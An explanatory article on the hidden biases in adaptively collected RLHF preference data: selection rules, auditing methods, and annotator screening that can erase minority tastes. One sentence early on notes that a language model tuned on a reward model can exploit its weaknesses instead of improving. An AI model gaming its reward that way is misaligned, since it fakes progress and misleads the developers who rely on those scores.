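# Reusing adaptively collected preference data: hidden biases and how to handle them

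## What adaptively collected preference data are

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two AI responses to it, and a judgement by a person or an automated judge of which response is better. Developers use these data mainly to tune language models towards answers that people like, but also to rank models against one another. Collection is adaptive when the collector uses the answers already received to decide what to label next or whom to ask. This reduces the number of labels needed, but it also means that some kinds of prompt, response or person appear far more often than they would in a random sample. Someone who later reuses the data may not be able to see this from the rows alone.

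### From a prompt to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer, and the dataset gains a row containing the prompt, both answers and a label showing which one was preferred.

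Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook that shares the survey's title, that a response marked as chosen is only better than the alternative shown. Both may be correct, or both wrong. GPT-4's answer might lose if it were paired with a different one. The labels therefore depend on who or what picked the alternatives, even if no annotator ever makes a mistake.

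A reward model turns many such rows into a scoring rule. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number for each response. To connect the numbers with the choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and sets the log-odds that one item beats another to the difference of their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

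If A scores one point more than B, A should win 1/(1 + e^(−1)) of the time, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0, and a single score has no absolute meaning.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each row is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. This is 0.31 if the model scored the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner one point below. The developer then tunes the language model towards higher-scoring responses, using the reward model's scores in place of annotators' judgements. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model can exploit weaknesses in these scores instead of improving, which is one reason to care about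 the regions where the reward model was trained on few comparisons.

### The adaptive loop

Labels are expensive. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract with a data vendor, and describes a typical contract as delivering weekly batches over six weeks. Many comparisons also teach little. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, offer chess as an analogy: a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals almost nothing about how strong either of them is. Hence the wish to spend the budget on comparisons whose outcome would improve the model most. Their general procedure runs in a loop:

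1. Train a reward model on the labels collected so far.
2. Use it to rate the unlabelled candidates by how useful a label would be.
3. Choose a batch, up to the budget for the round.
4. Send the batch to annotators.
5. Add the answers to the dataset and go back to the first step.

The second and third steps make up the selection rule. Some rules favour near-ties and some favour large gaps, so knowing only that a dataset was adaptively collected is not enough to determine which way it is skewed.

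*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of the loop. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families answer each prompt, and the pipeline selects one of the 435 possible pairs of responses. It chooses the pair using an ensemble of small reward models, with their average as the predicted score and their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. A large language model, instead of human annotators, rates both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The pipeline then trains the ensemble on the enlarged dataset before the next batch of prompts.

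The simple alternative is to fix a pool of prompts and response pairs, draw from it uniformly at random, and label each pair drawn. The sample then differs from the pool only by chance, so an average over the sample estimates the same average over the pool. No label affects the next draw. In the adaptive loop, a few early labels, some perhaps careless, shape the first reward model and, through it, all later data collection. As a result, two runs on the same pool can end with different datasets.

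In adaptively collected data, the choice of pairs depends on earlier answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes an algorithm that ends by having annotators label all the selected pairs again. It does this because the confidence guarantee it relies on holds only when the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the final fit.

A fixed rule can also skew a dataset, with no feedback involved. For example, a collector might always pair a small model's answer with a large model's answer. Someone inheriting data has to ask about both kinds of skew, since a fixed skew is usually easier to describe than one that changed from week to week.

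### What the collector selects

A collector can select prompts, responses, pairs or annotators, and often selects several of these at once.

Prompt selection is easy to overlook because it can look like routine data cleaning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The product generates millions of interactions, far too many to label. After filtering for privacy and safety, the pipeline groups prompts by similarity and removes near-duplicates. It limits each character to 3% of the conversations, however popular, and keeps at least 10% of the sample for opening turns. These choices are sensible for training, but anyone who later counted conversations in the curated set to learn which characters people like would get the wrong answer.

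Responses tend to come from the latest version of the model being trained, or from closely related models. Lambert calls such data "on-policy". The reason, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), is that once tuning has changed the language model, a reward model trained on the old version's text has to score text unlike its training data. In that paper's online experiments, the researchers kept gathering labels on new output and retrained the reward model 19 more times. Nie and colleagues developed 15 generations of their chat model, adding conversations with deployed versions to the data for later ones. Such collection is adaptive even if someone then draws the pairs at random, because earlier labels shaped the model that wrote the responses.

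Pair selection is the choice of which responses to compare. In the Meta pipeline, it includes a filter on differences in length and number of emoji, meant to keep the reward model from learning superficial cues. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote, chooses pairs of models rather than pairs of responses. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site concentrated votes on models of similar strength, where the ranking was least certain.

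Annotators can also be selected adaptively. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions that designers face here, including how many annotators to hire, whether to draw them at random or make them representative, and whether to remove those who give too many unexpected answers. Such removal is adaptive selection because it depends on the answers. It can exclude annotators with uncommon tastes as well as careless ones, because the two can look much alike. Some collectors also choose the annotator for each item. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats this choice as a separate step in the active learning loop that determines whether a person or a language model gives the label, and which person or model.

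### Draws, cut-offs and volunteers

How an algorithm chooses candidates determines what a later user can reconstruct. In a recorded random draw, the algorithm gives each candidate a probability, selects at random according to those probabilities, and saves them. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) describes one scheme as a biased coin toss, with better odds for more interesting candidates. If the log survives, a later analyst knows how strongly the algorithm favoured each item and can weight the data accordingly.

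A deterministic top-k rule selects the k highest-rated candidates. The others have no chance of selection in that round, so reweighting cannot recover the missing comparisons. Random selection can use the same ratings. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, note that a collector may either take the top-rated items or draw items with probabilities proportional to their ratings. Documentation that gives only a dataset's rating formula therefore omits an important fact, whether selection was deterministic or random. Even randomly selected data can be reweighted only if someone saved the probabilities or kept enough of the system to recompute them.

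When people choose to take part, no algorithm assigns them a probability of being included. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, who chose to visit and typed whatever they liked; 77% of the conversations were in English. The site drew the model pairs with known probabilities that depended on earlier votes, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) adds that the sampling weights also change as models join and retire. An analyst with the logs can correct for which models were paired, but the logs contain no probabilities for who took part or what they asked.

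### Selectors, consumers and the three reuses

The selector is the model whose predictions drive the selection rule. The consumer is the model or analysis that later uses the collected data. Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, used these names for learning algorithms, but a consumer can also be a leaderboard or a survey estimate. They gave three reasons for deliberately using a different selector and consumer. The selector must be fast because an annotator is waiting for the next item, while the final model can be slow. The best model may still be unknown when labelling starts. An organisation may also want to label data once and use them for many problems. Even Melikidze and colleagues, who control their whole pipeline, train the reward model they evaluate separately from the ensemble that selected the data.

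The difference grows over time. Lowell and colleagues observe that labelled data tend to outlast models, because labels are expensive and machine learning moves quickly. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes Burr Settles's 2009 warning that a training set built this way is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it" and may be less useful once the field moves to another kind of model. Preference data are still routinely reused. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, trained a new reward model partly on two existing public collections, Skywork Reward Preference 80K and HelpSteer3, and used HelpSteer3's validation split for part of its evaluation.

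Three kinds of reuse cause most of the problems. They differ in their target quantity, which is the number the later user wants to estimate for a stated population of prompts, response pairs and people.

- Training another reward model. The target quantity is how well the new model predicts preferences on the prompts and responses it will have to score in use.
- Benchmarking. The target quantity is each system's score under a stated mix of opponents, prompts and judges. Chiang and colleagues by default aim at a uniform distribution over model pairs, so that every pairing counts equally however many votes it happened to attract.
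- Estimating what a population prefers. The target quantity might be the share of a country's adults who prefer one style of answer to another. Liu and colleagues stress that the analyst first has to decide between an average over everyone, a figure for a subgroup and a prediction for each person.

A sample that suits one purpose can mislead when reused for another. Suppose model A beats model B 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% of the time on hard ones, and four-fifths of real prompts are easy. A's true win rate is then 82%. A selection rule that favors uncertain outcomes might fill four-fifths of the dataset with hard prompts. This could be an excellent way to teach a reward model about hard prompts, but A's raw win rate in the dataset would be 58%, even though every label is correct.

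Melikidze and colleagues found that a way of choosing response pairs can produce a better chatbot but a worse reward model. They trained the same base model on datasets that differed in how the pairs were chosen, once as a reward model and once as a chatbot. For the chatbot they used direct preference optimization, which tunes the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Scores are gains over the base model on standard benchmarks. Pairs drawn at random gave +0.278 for the reward model and +0.046 for the chatbot. An adaptive rule that picks the most uncertain pair gave +0.297 and +0.016. By the researchers' thresholds, the reward model's improvement over random pairs is too small to count, but the chatbot's loss is real. A fixed rule that always pairs a small Qwen model with a large one produced the best chatbot in the comparison, at +0.137, and the worst reward model,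 at +0.100.

The labels in that experiment came from an AI judge, and human annotators might have produced different margins. Adaptive selection can also work better than random selection. Two rules that Melikidze and colleagues designed to seek out large differences in quality beat random pairs in both uses. Tomanek and Morik, working with older classifiers, likewise found that data selected for one learner helped another more than a random sample did in most of their pairings, but not all. They could not tell which pairings would work without looking at the particular problem.

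## Checking which comparisons were over-selected

The first step is to find out what rule the collector used to choose comparisons, since a dataset's documentation may say only that the collector labelled the most "informative" pairs.

### How the rules choose

Take one prompt with four candidate responses, and a selector that consists of two reward models. (Real ensembles are larger.)

| Response | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Average | Uncertainty |
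|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | ±0.6 |
| B | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | ±1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | ±0.1 |
| D | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | ±1.2 |

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the two models' scores, which is half the difference between them. This gives each response a range, which for A is 2.2 to 3.4. In the formulas below, r is the average score, "low" and "high" are the ends of the range, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry curve, and p is the predicted probability that the first response in a pair beats the second.

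| Rule | Picks the pair with | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability near one half | the smallest difference between r₁ and r₂ | C and D |
| Ensemble disagreement | the largest H(average p) − average H(p), where H is entropy | A and B |
| Largest uncertainty about the pair | the largest s(high₁ − low₂) − s(low₁ − high₂) | B and D |
| D-optimal design | the largest determinant of the sum of p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference in features | B and C |
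| Double Thompson sampling | the highest scores in two random draws | A and B |
| Largest predicted gap | the largest difference between r₁ and r₂ | A and C |
| Largest optimistic gap | the largest s(high₁ − low₂) | A and D |

Between them, the rules choose all six possible pairs.

The near-one-half rule picks the pair whose predicted win probability is closest to one half. Here that pair is C and D, because D's average score is only 0.1 above C's, which gives D a 52% chance of winning. The rule doesn't account for the fact that both responses are weak, or for why the probability is close to one half. This can happen when both models predict a toss-up or when they disagree. In this case they disagree, with one giving D an 80% chance and the other 23%.

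Ensemble disagreement separates these two cases. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) measure it as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. Entropy is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and falls to 0 as a prediction approaches certainty. If both models predict 50%, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's entropy is only 0.47, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. In the example, the pair A and B has the highest disagreement, 0.37, because one model gives A a 27% chance and the other 93%.

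The third rule uses each response's own score range. B's chance of beating D could be anywhere from 27% to 98%, the widest interval of any pair, so this rule ranks the pair first. But both models score B exactly 1.4 points above D, so the rule based on model disagreement ranks the same pair last. A dataset card could describe either rule as "uncertainty sampling".

Zhao and Jun object to choosing comparisons by interval width, because the interval for a score gap can be wide and still lie entirely on one side of zero, in which case the winner is already clear. Their alternative subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the half-width of its interval. If the two responses' uncertainties add up, this rule picks C and D. They also analyse a case with many clear pairs and one near-tie. A rule based on width alone keeps relabelling the clear pairs until it has resolved the near-tie, while theirs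 leaves them alone and uses a large share of its labels on the near-tie. A dataset collected this way can contain the same comparison many times.

D-optimal design chooses the batch that most shrinks the volume of plausible values for the reward model's parameters, rather than targeting any single prediction. When choosing one pair, with all directions equally uncertain beforehand, this means picking the pair with the largest product of p(1 − p) and the squared distance between the two responses' features. The first factor is larger for close contests and the second for unlike responses. In the example, suppose the model uses two features, the one behind its current scores and the number of worked examples in the response, which so far has no weight. If B contains no worked examples, C four, and A and D two each, the product is 2.7 for B and C and no more than about 1.0 for any other pair.

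Double Thompson sampling comes from research on finding the best option quickly. It draws a random score for every response from within its range and keeps the highest, then draws again until a different response comes out on top. A's score never falls below 2.2, whereas C's never exceeds 0.6 and D's never exceeds 1.8. Only A and B can win, so the rule compares the two strong responses. (In the version that Melikidze and colleagues use, it picks the second response at random if it reaches a limit on redraws.)

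The remaining rules select pairs with large score gaps. The plain version picks the pair with the largest difference in average score. The optimistic version, which Melikidze and colleagues call DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest difference that the ranges allow, so it selects the uncertain D over the well-understood C. Their other gap rule, double reversed Thompson sampling, pairs the highest scorer in one random draw with the lowest scorer in another. Although the choice is random, in the example it always pairs A or B with C or D, so the probability of comparing A with B, or C with D, is zero.

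### What the rules have collected

Melikidze and colleagues compared the datasets that several of these rules produced from the same prompts and pool of responses. The table shows the AI judge's average scores, out of 5, for the preferred and rejected responses, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Selection | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
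| Largest uncertainty about the pair | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| Largest optimistic gap | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |

The responses that lost in pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling were, on average, slightly better than those that won in random pairs. Someone who merged the two datasets and treated "rejected" as a sign of poor quality would badly misjudge the responses' quality.

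The rules also favoured different source models. Random selection used all 30 models about equally, double Thompson sampling strongly favoured recent, large models, and the largest-uncertainty rule over-selected small, older ones. According to Melikidze and colleagues, this is because large models score near the maximum almost every time, so the selector's predictions for them have little uncertainty, while small models sometimes do well but often fail. Anyone reusing data collected with the largest-uncertainty rule would therefore get disproportionately many answers from small, older models, although nobody intended this.

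Shen and colleagues plotted the selected pairs in a toy problem with only two features, so the patterns are easy to see. D-optimal design often compared many different points with the same one. In a real dataset, this would show up as a few responses that appear in many comparisons. The largest-gap rule matched extreme points with many others, and the near-one-half rule paired points with similar rewards.

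Some skews come from the way a rule measures uncertainty. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures it with gradients, which describe how training on a response would change the language model's parameters. The size of a gradient depends on the length of the response, so the rule selects partly on length unless the collector rescales all gradients to the same size. Rescaling improved results on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries of Reddit posts, probably because the summaries vary less in length.

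The same selection rule can also collect different kinds of pairs in different rounds. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier method, which chose pairs partly by the largest predicted gap, did well in its first round and badly later. Early on, the selector's predictions about which response is much better are often wrong, so many of the pairs it picks have labels that contradict those predictions. Once the selector has improved, the pairs with the largest predicted gaps are mostly ones with an obvious winner. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is a good reason to audit a dataset round by round.

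Collectors also combine selection rules. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination that first keeps the prompts on which the language model is least sure of its own answers, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. It gave little or no gain over random selection in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Data collected this way could contain both unusual prompts and easy comparisons, and an audit of only the prompts or only the gaps would miss one of the two.

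### Odd items and repeats

A selector is often uncertain about an item because the item is unusual. *Mind Your Outliers* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) found that active learning failed to beat random selection across five models and four datasets in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The selection methods kept choosing groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it. When the researchers removed such questions from the pool, active learning became more efficient. Current models can read text in images, so the particular outliers have changed, but the same problem can arise whenever some candidates stay uncertain no matter how many similar ones the collector labels.

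Melo and colleagues found that the ensemble-disagreement rule selected repetitive preference data. They used it to choose batches of 320 from about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Only around 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the rule sometimes chose the same post more than ten times in one batch.

They give two reasons. The first is that the rule is designed to select one item at a time, with the model updated on each label before the next selection. Retraining a large model after every label would be too expensive, so collectors work in batches and score all candidates before any new label arrives. If uncertainty is high for one post, every pair of summaries of that post gets a high score, although labelling the first few would have removed most of the uncertainty about the rest. The second reason is that ensembles and similar methods give biased estimates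 of a language model's uncertainty.

The near-one-half rule is also vulnerable to noisy labels. If people are evenly split on a pair, it stays near 50% however much data the selector has, so the rule can keep choosing it. Melo and colleagues note that annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time in this kind of work. In their experiments, selecting on total uncertainty produced much worse models than selecting on disagreement between models. This fits the explanation, but they did not measure how noisy the selected labels were.

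Melo and colleagues' own method adds a bonus for prompts that lie far from those already chosen. With this bonus, nearly every batch contained only distinct prompts, and the method needed about a third fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data. But they warn that the bonus may favour nonsensical prompts if these are scattered widely across the model's representation of text, so a dataset with no duplicates may still contain many outliers.

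### How repeated collection loses contrasts

So far the candidates have been fixed. In on-policy collection, they change each round along with the model that writes them. Lin and colleagues, for example, draw 1,000 prompts per round, have the current model write three responses to each, and select 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. They use the current model's responses so that it can learn from better and better ones.

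As the model improves, weak responses become rare, and so do comparisons between good and weak responses. If a share w of responses is weak, a random pair contains one good and one weak response with probability 2w(1 − w). That is 48% of pairs when 40% of responses are weak, 9.5% when 5% are weak, and about 2% when 1% are weak. This decline happens even when pairs are chosen at random. Favoring pairs of two strong responses speeds it up. Favoring pairs with large gaps slows it down, but those pairs can still only come from responses that the current model produces.

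An experiment by Melikidze and colleagues shows that missing weak responses can hurt training. They ran the same gap-seeking rule on different pools of source models and used the data to tune a chatbot. A pool of only the 15 largest models did substantially worse than the full pool of 30, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest stayed competitive with the full pool. Because the experiment used one fixed set of responses, it doesn't show how fast weak responses disappear over real rounds of collection.

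Keeping the data from early rounds helps only partly. The early rows compare the first model's responses with each other, and the late rows do the same for the last model's. Unless someone deliberately mixed the two, few rows compare an early response with a late one, so a new reward model has to infer how the two compare from whatever features they share. This matters most if the reward model will score a small or badly trained chatbot, whose mistakes no longer appear in the final rounds.

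### The audit

An audit compares the candidates that the rule selected with those it didn't. It needs each round's full candidate pool, with the selected items marked. The comparison has to be at the level where selection took place, whether prompts or pairs. Melikidze and colleagues label one pair for every prompt, so the rule can skew only which of the 435 possible pairs is labeled. A collector who also skips prompts needs to check the selection of prompts separately.

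Start with one characteristic at a time. Suppose a round had 10,000 candidate pairs, of which the rule selected 500. Coding prompts account for 1,000 of the candidates and 150 of the selected pairs. The selection rate is then 15% for coding and 3.9% for everything else, so a coding pair was nearly four times as likely to enter the dataset. The characteristics most worth checking are:

- Topic and language of the prompt, including how often the same prompt or a near-copy recurs.
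- Length of each response, and the difference in length within a pair.
- Source model and version. It is best to tabulate the two models in a pair together, because a dataset can use every model equally often and still never compare the large ones with the small ones.
- Predicted gap, using the selector's scores from the time of selection. Scores from the finished selector will not do, since it has since trained on these very labels. An independent reward model gives a useful second opinion.
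- Annotator agreement, meaning how often several people who judge the same pair choose the same response.

Annotator agreement is harder to compare because unselected candidates have no labels. The only way is to draw random samples of selected and unselected pairs and have several annotators judge each pair. A few hundred pairs from each group will reveal a large difference. If agreement is much lower among the selected pairs, the rule has probably been selecting near-ties or confusing prompts, and reading twenty or thirty of those pairs usually shows which.

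Checking one characteristic at a time can miss combinations. A rule might select short answers to coding questions and long answers to personal ones, leaving the overall distributions of length and topic unchanged. A classifier trained to predict whether the rule selected a candidate can detect such patterns. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same half of the data, training or test, prevents the classifier from succeeding by recognising prompts. Its score is how often it ranks a random selected candidate above a random unselected one, so 50% means it cannot tell them apart and 100% means it always can. Repeating the training and testing with the "selected" labels shuffled shows how far the score can move from 50% by chance.

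It helps to run the classifier twice. The first run should use only characteristics that a later user might care about, such as topic, length, source model and the text itself. If it predicts selection well, the characteristics it relies on are the ones to investigate. The second run adds the selector's scores and uncertainties to check whether the documentation describes the selection accurately. If the documented rule is deterministic and picks the most uncertain pairs, the classifier should predict selection almost perfectly from those numbers. If it doesn't, the collector probably applied an undocumented filter or saved the wrong version of the selector.

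A success rate near 50% is reassuring only about the characteristics given to the classifier. A high rate does not prove that the data are unsuitable. For example, heavy selection on the source model may do no harm if preferences depend only on the text of the responses and the dataset covers that text well.

The last step is to divide the pool into cells, for example by topic and by the two source models, and list those with candidates but no selected comparisons. Small cells can have no selections by chance. If the rule drew at random and took none of n similar candidates, the true selection rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a cell with 300 candidates and no selections is compatible with a rate of up to 1%. If the probabilities for a random draw were saved, they show whether the candidates in that cell could have been selected. If the rule used a deterministic cut-off, reweighting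 cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

The pool itself may also have gaps. Comparing it with a sample of the prompts and responses the new model will be used on can reveal, for instance, that the collector never generated answers in Spanish. A simple method is to find the most similar labelled item in the dataset for each item in that sample, and then read the sample items whose nearest match is still far away.

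### If the collector discarded the candidates

Many datasets contain only the selected rows. Without the unselected candidates there are no selection rates, but a good deal remains checkable.

The rows can give clues about which rule selected them. Scoring both responses in every row with an independent reward model shows how the score gaps are distributed. Pairs with two high, similar scores suggest something like double Thompson sampling, while pairs with one high and one very low score suggest a rule that favors large gaps. Mediocre pairs from small models suggest a rule that favors uncertainty. Repeated prompts suggest a rule that didn't account for the rest of the batch, and a few responses that recur throughout the dataset may be the anchors of a D-optimal design. These patterns are not proof, since a fixed pairing of small models with large ones would also produce wide gaps.

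Time stamps, or even just the order of the rows, can help identify the first batch. If the collector chose that batch at random, which is common because the selector has no labels to learn from yet, it is a small random sample of the original pool. Later batches can be compared with it on everything in the list above, including annotator agreement. If the responses come from a model that changed between rounds, this comparison mixes the effects of the selection rule and the model change. Comparing only the prompts avoids this, because they do not depend on the model.

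Anyone can rebuild the pool of candidate responses if the prompts are public and the source models are open-weight, and with a saved copy of the selector they can also rerun the selection. The new responses will be worded differently, so the result is an approximation. It works better for estimating how often the rule would choose a small model, for example, than for recovering the probability that a particular row was selected. It does not work for models that a company has since withdrawn.

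Failing that, the user can train the same kind of classifier to distinguish the dataset from a fresh sample of the prompts and responses that matter for the new purpose. This measures the total mismatch, which is often what the user most needs to know, but it doesn't show whether missing items were never candidates or were candidates that the rule didn't select. Only the collector can answer that. Asking is worthwhile because a rule is far easier to correct for when someone can describe it precisely than when the user has to infer it from the dataset.

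## Checking whose judgements were over-selected

A dataset can cover a fair mix of prompts and responses and still record the opinions of only a few kinds of people. Collectors choose annotators as well as comparisons, partly with algorithms and partly through ordinary quality control. In both cases, whether an annotator gets more work often depends on their earlier answers.

### How a pool of annotators becomes unrepresentative

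A common cause of over-selection is screening, in which new annotators label test comparisons and the collector drops those who disagree too often with the researchers' labels or with the majority of other annotators. This can exclude careful people with uncommon tastes as well as careless ones. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) notes that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known projects that trained language models on human feedback. A collector who required 75% agreement would allow at most 25% disagreement, a limit within that normal range.

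*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that scoring high on the standard agreement measures requires removing annotators or labels that differ from the rest. High reported agreement may therefore reflect how strictly the collector screened people and reveal little about how far people in general agree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* observes that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all, so a dataset's documentation may not make clear how much screening affected agreement.

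Routing has a similar effect on the people who pass. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) gives each annotator an estimated accuracy and a maximum workload, then assigns each selected item to one person. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes considering mood and fatigue as well as past reliability. If such a system underestimates a group's reliability, it sends that group less work and so collects less of the evidence that could correct the estimate.

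Some collectors do the opposite and look for annotators who disagree with the majority. A model can learn what a minority thinks from their judgements, but the minority's views are then overrepresented in the raw data.

The pool of raters can also change without anyone intending it. Rules that favour near-ties make the work harder, so some raters may leave. Suppose a project starts with 50 specialists and 50 non-specialists, and 45 specialists and 25 non-specialists remain by the time the hard comparisons arrive. If everyone works equally fast, the specialists' share of the labels rises from 50% to 64%. The raters who stay may also judge differently as the work goes on, which is the subject of *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). A change in the answers between early and late rounds could therefore come from different comparisons, different raters, or the same raters getting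 tired.

### When a minority taste looks like carelessness

Suppose researchers have labelled 100 test comparisons. In 60 of them one answer is plainly wrong. In the other 40 both answers are correct, but one is short and the other detailed, and the researchers prefer the short one, as do most people. Three annotators take the test:

| Annotator | Agrees with researchers | Estimated reliability | Same answer when asked again |
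|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, likes short answers, slips 5% of the time | 95% | 2.94 | about 90% |
| Careful, likes detailed answers, never slips | 60% | 0.41 | 100% |
| Careless, reads one comparison in five and guesses the rest | 60% | 0.41 | 52% |

The reliability estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of agreements to disagreements. It follows a formula that Freedman and colleagues use for an annotator's "rationality", β, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model.

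An annotator with β = 0 picks at random, while one with a very large β almost always picks the higher-scoring response. The table treats all 100 score gaps as equal. Estimating β from agreement requires deciding which response is better, and the researchers used their own taste to decide this for 40 of the comparisons. The most consistent annotator in the table gets the same estimate as the one who mostly guesses.

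A 70% cut-off would remove both. Weighting is less drastic but has much the same result. If ten careful annotators choose between a short answer and a detailed one, and two of them prefer detail, a simple count gives the detailed answer 20% of the vote. Weighting the votes by estimated reliability reduces that to about 3%.

The last column suggests a remedy: asking some questions twice. It also helps to see where the disagreements fall, because the annotator who likes detail disagrees only on the 40 comparisons that depend on taste, while the careless one also gets about 24 of the 60 plain ones wrong.

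Reliability weighting works well when a true answer exists. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use it for questions such as how hard a delivery route is, and explicitly attribute couriers' differing judgements to expertise rather than preference. They prove that, under this assumption, allowing for different reliabilities gives more precise estimates than treating everyone alike. The assumption becomes a problem when a collector applies the same method to tone, politics or the right amount of detail, where judgements can differ because people's preferences do.

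Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) offer a statistical model, *NUTMEG*, for cases where both problems occur. It estimates how often each person answers carelessly, but lets each group have its own correct label for an item. They tested it on simulated data from 150 annotators, split 80/20 into a majority and a minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one correct label per item. The simulation favours NUTMEG because everyone in a group shares exactly the same opinion, unlike in real groups. Even so, its labels were less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because some items had too few minority annotators to tell disagreement from carelessness.

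No formula can determine by itself how much disagreement is genuine. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* describes circular reasoning in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use its supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement to accept. The review finds that most work avoids the problem by treating all variation as noise or all of it as real. In one approach it describes, annotators explain their labels, and people judge in a second round whether the explanations are valid. This costs more, but it uses information that agreement rates don't contain.

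### What annotator-selection algorithms collect

Freedman and colleagues let an algorithm decide when to ask for a judgement and whom to ask, given each annotator's reliability (β) and price. The most reliable annotator is not always the best choice. An annotator with a very high β picks the better response whether the score gap is one point or three, so the answers reveal only the order. An annotator with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 95% when it is three, so repeated answers also reveal the size of the gap.

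In their main simulation, a recommender system asks three simulated professors, one of whom answers at random, which kinds of research paper are more relevant to a student. The system made more accurate estimates and better recommendations when it chose which professor to ask than when the choice was random. But all the professors share one set of underlying values and differ only in how reliably they report them. The second application treats COVID-19 tests as annotators, which fit this assumption better than people with different tastes would. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated rationality could correlate with education or cultural background, in which case the system might ask some groups too rarely.

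Freedman's later work, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), reverses the assumption. It learns several reward functions and gives each annotator their own mix of them, while fixing β at 1 for everyone. This preserves minority tastes, but a careless annotator may look like someone with unusual tastes.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) extended D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the annotator together. They still assume one shared reward function, but each annotator can have a different β for each topic. They tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with annotators in 14 groups and prompts in 22 topics. They estimated the β values from preference data, then allowed each method 5,000 labels to train a reward model. For each prompt, the reward model picked the response it scored highest out of two to four,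 and the table shows the average human rating of its picks.

| What the algorithm selected | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (both random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Joint selection did best, but it beat random choice by only half a point to one point. Selecting comparisons alone did worse than no selection. These results are averages over all annotators, so we can't tell from them whether every group benefited. A group whose tastes differ from the shared reward function would tend to receive a low β, and the algorithm would treat its opinions as poor measurements of everyone else's.

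Other methods choose annotators for variety. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compared random choice of annotators with three rules. The first picks the person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far, the second picks the person whose previous items were least like the new one, and the third picks the person whose labelling history is least like other annotators'. The researchers simulated collection from three existing datasets by revealing stored labels one at a time, and trained a small language model to predict the spread of opinion.

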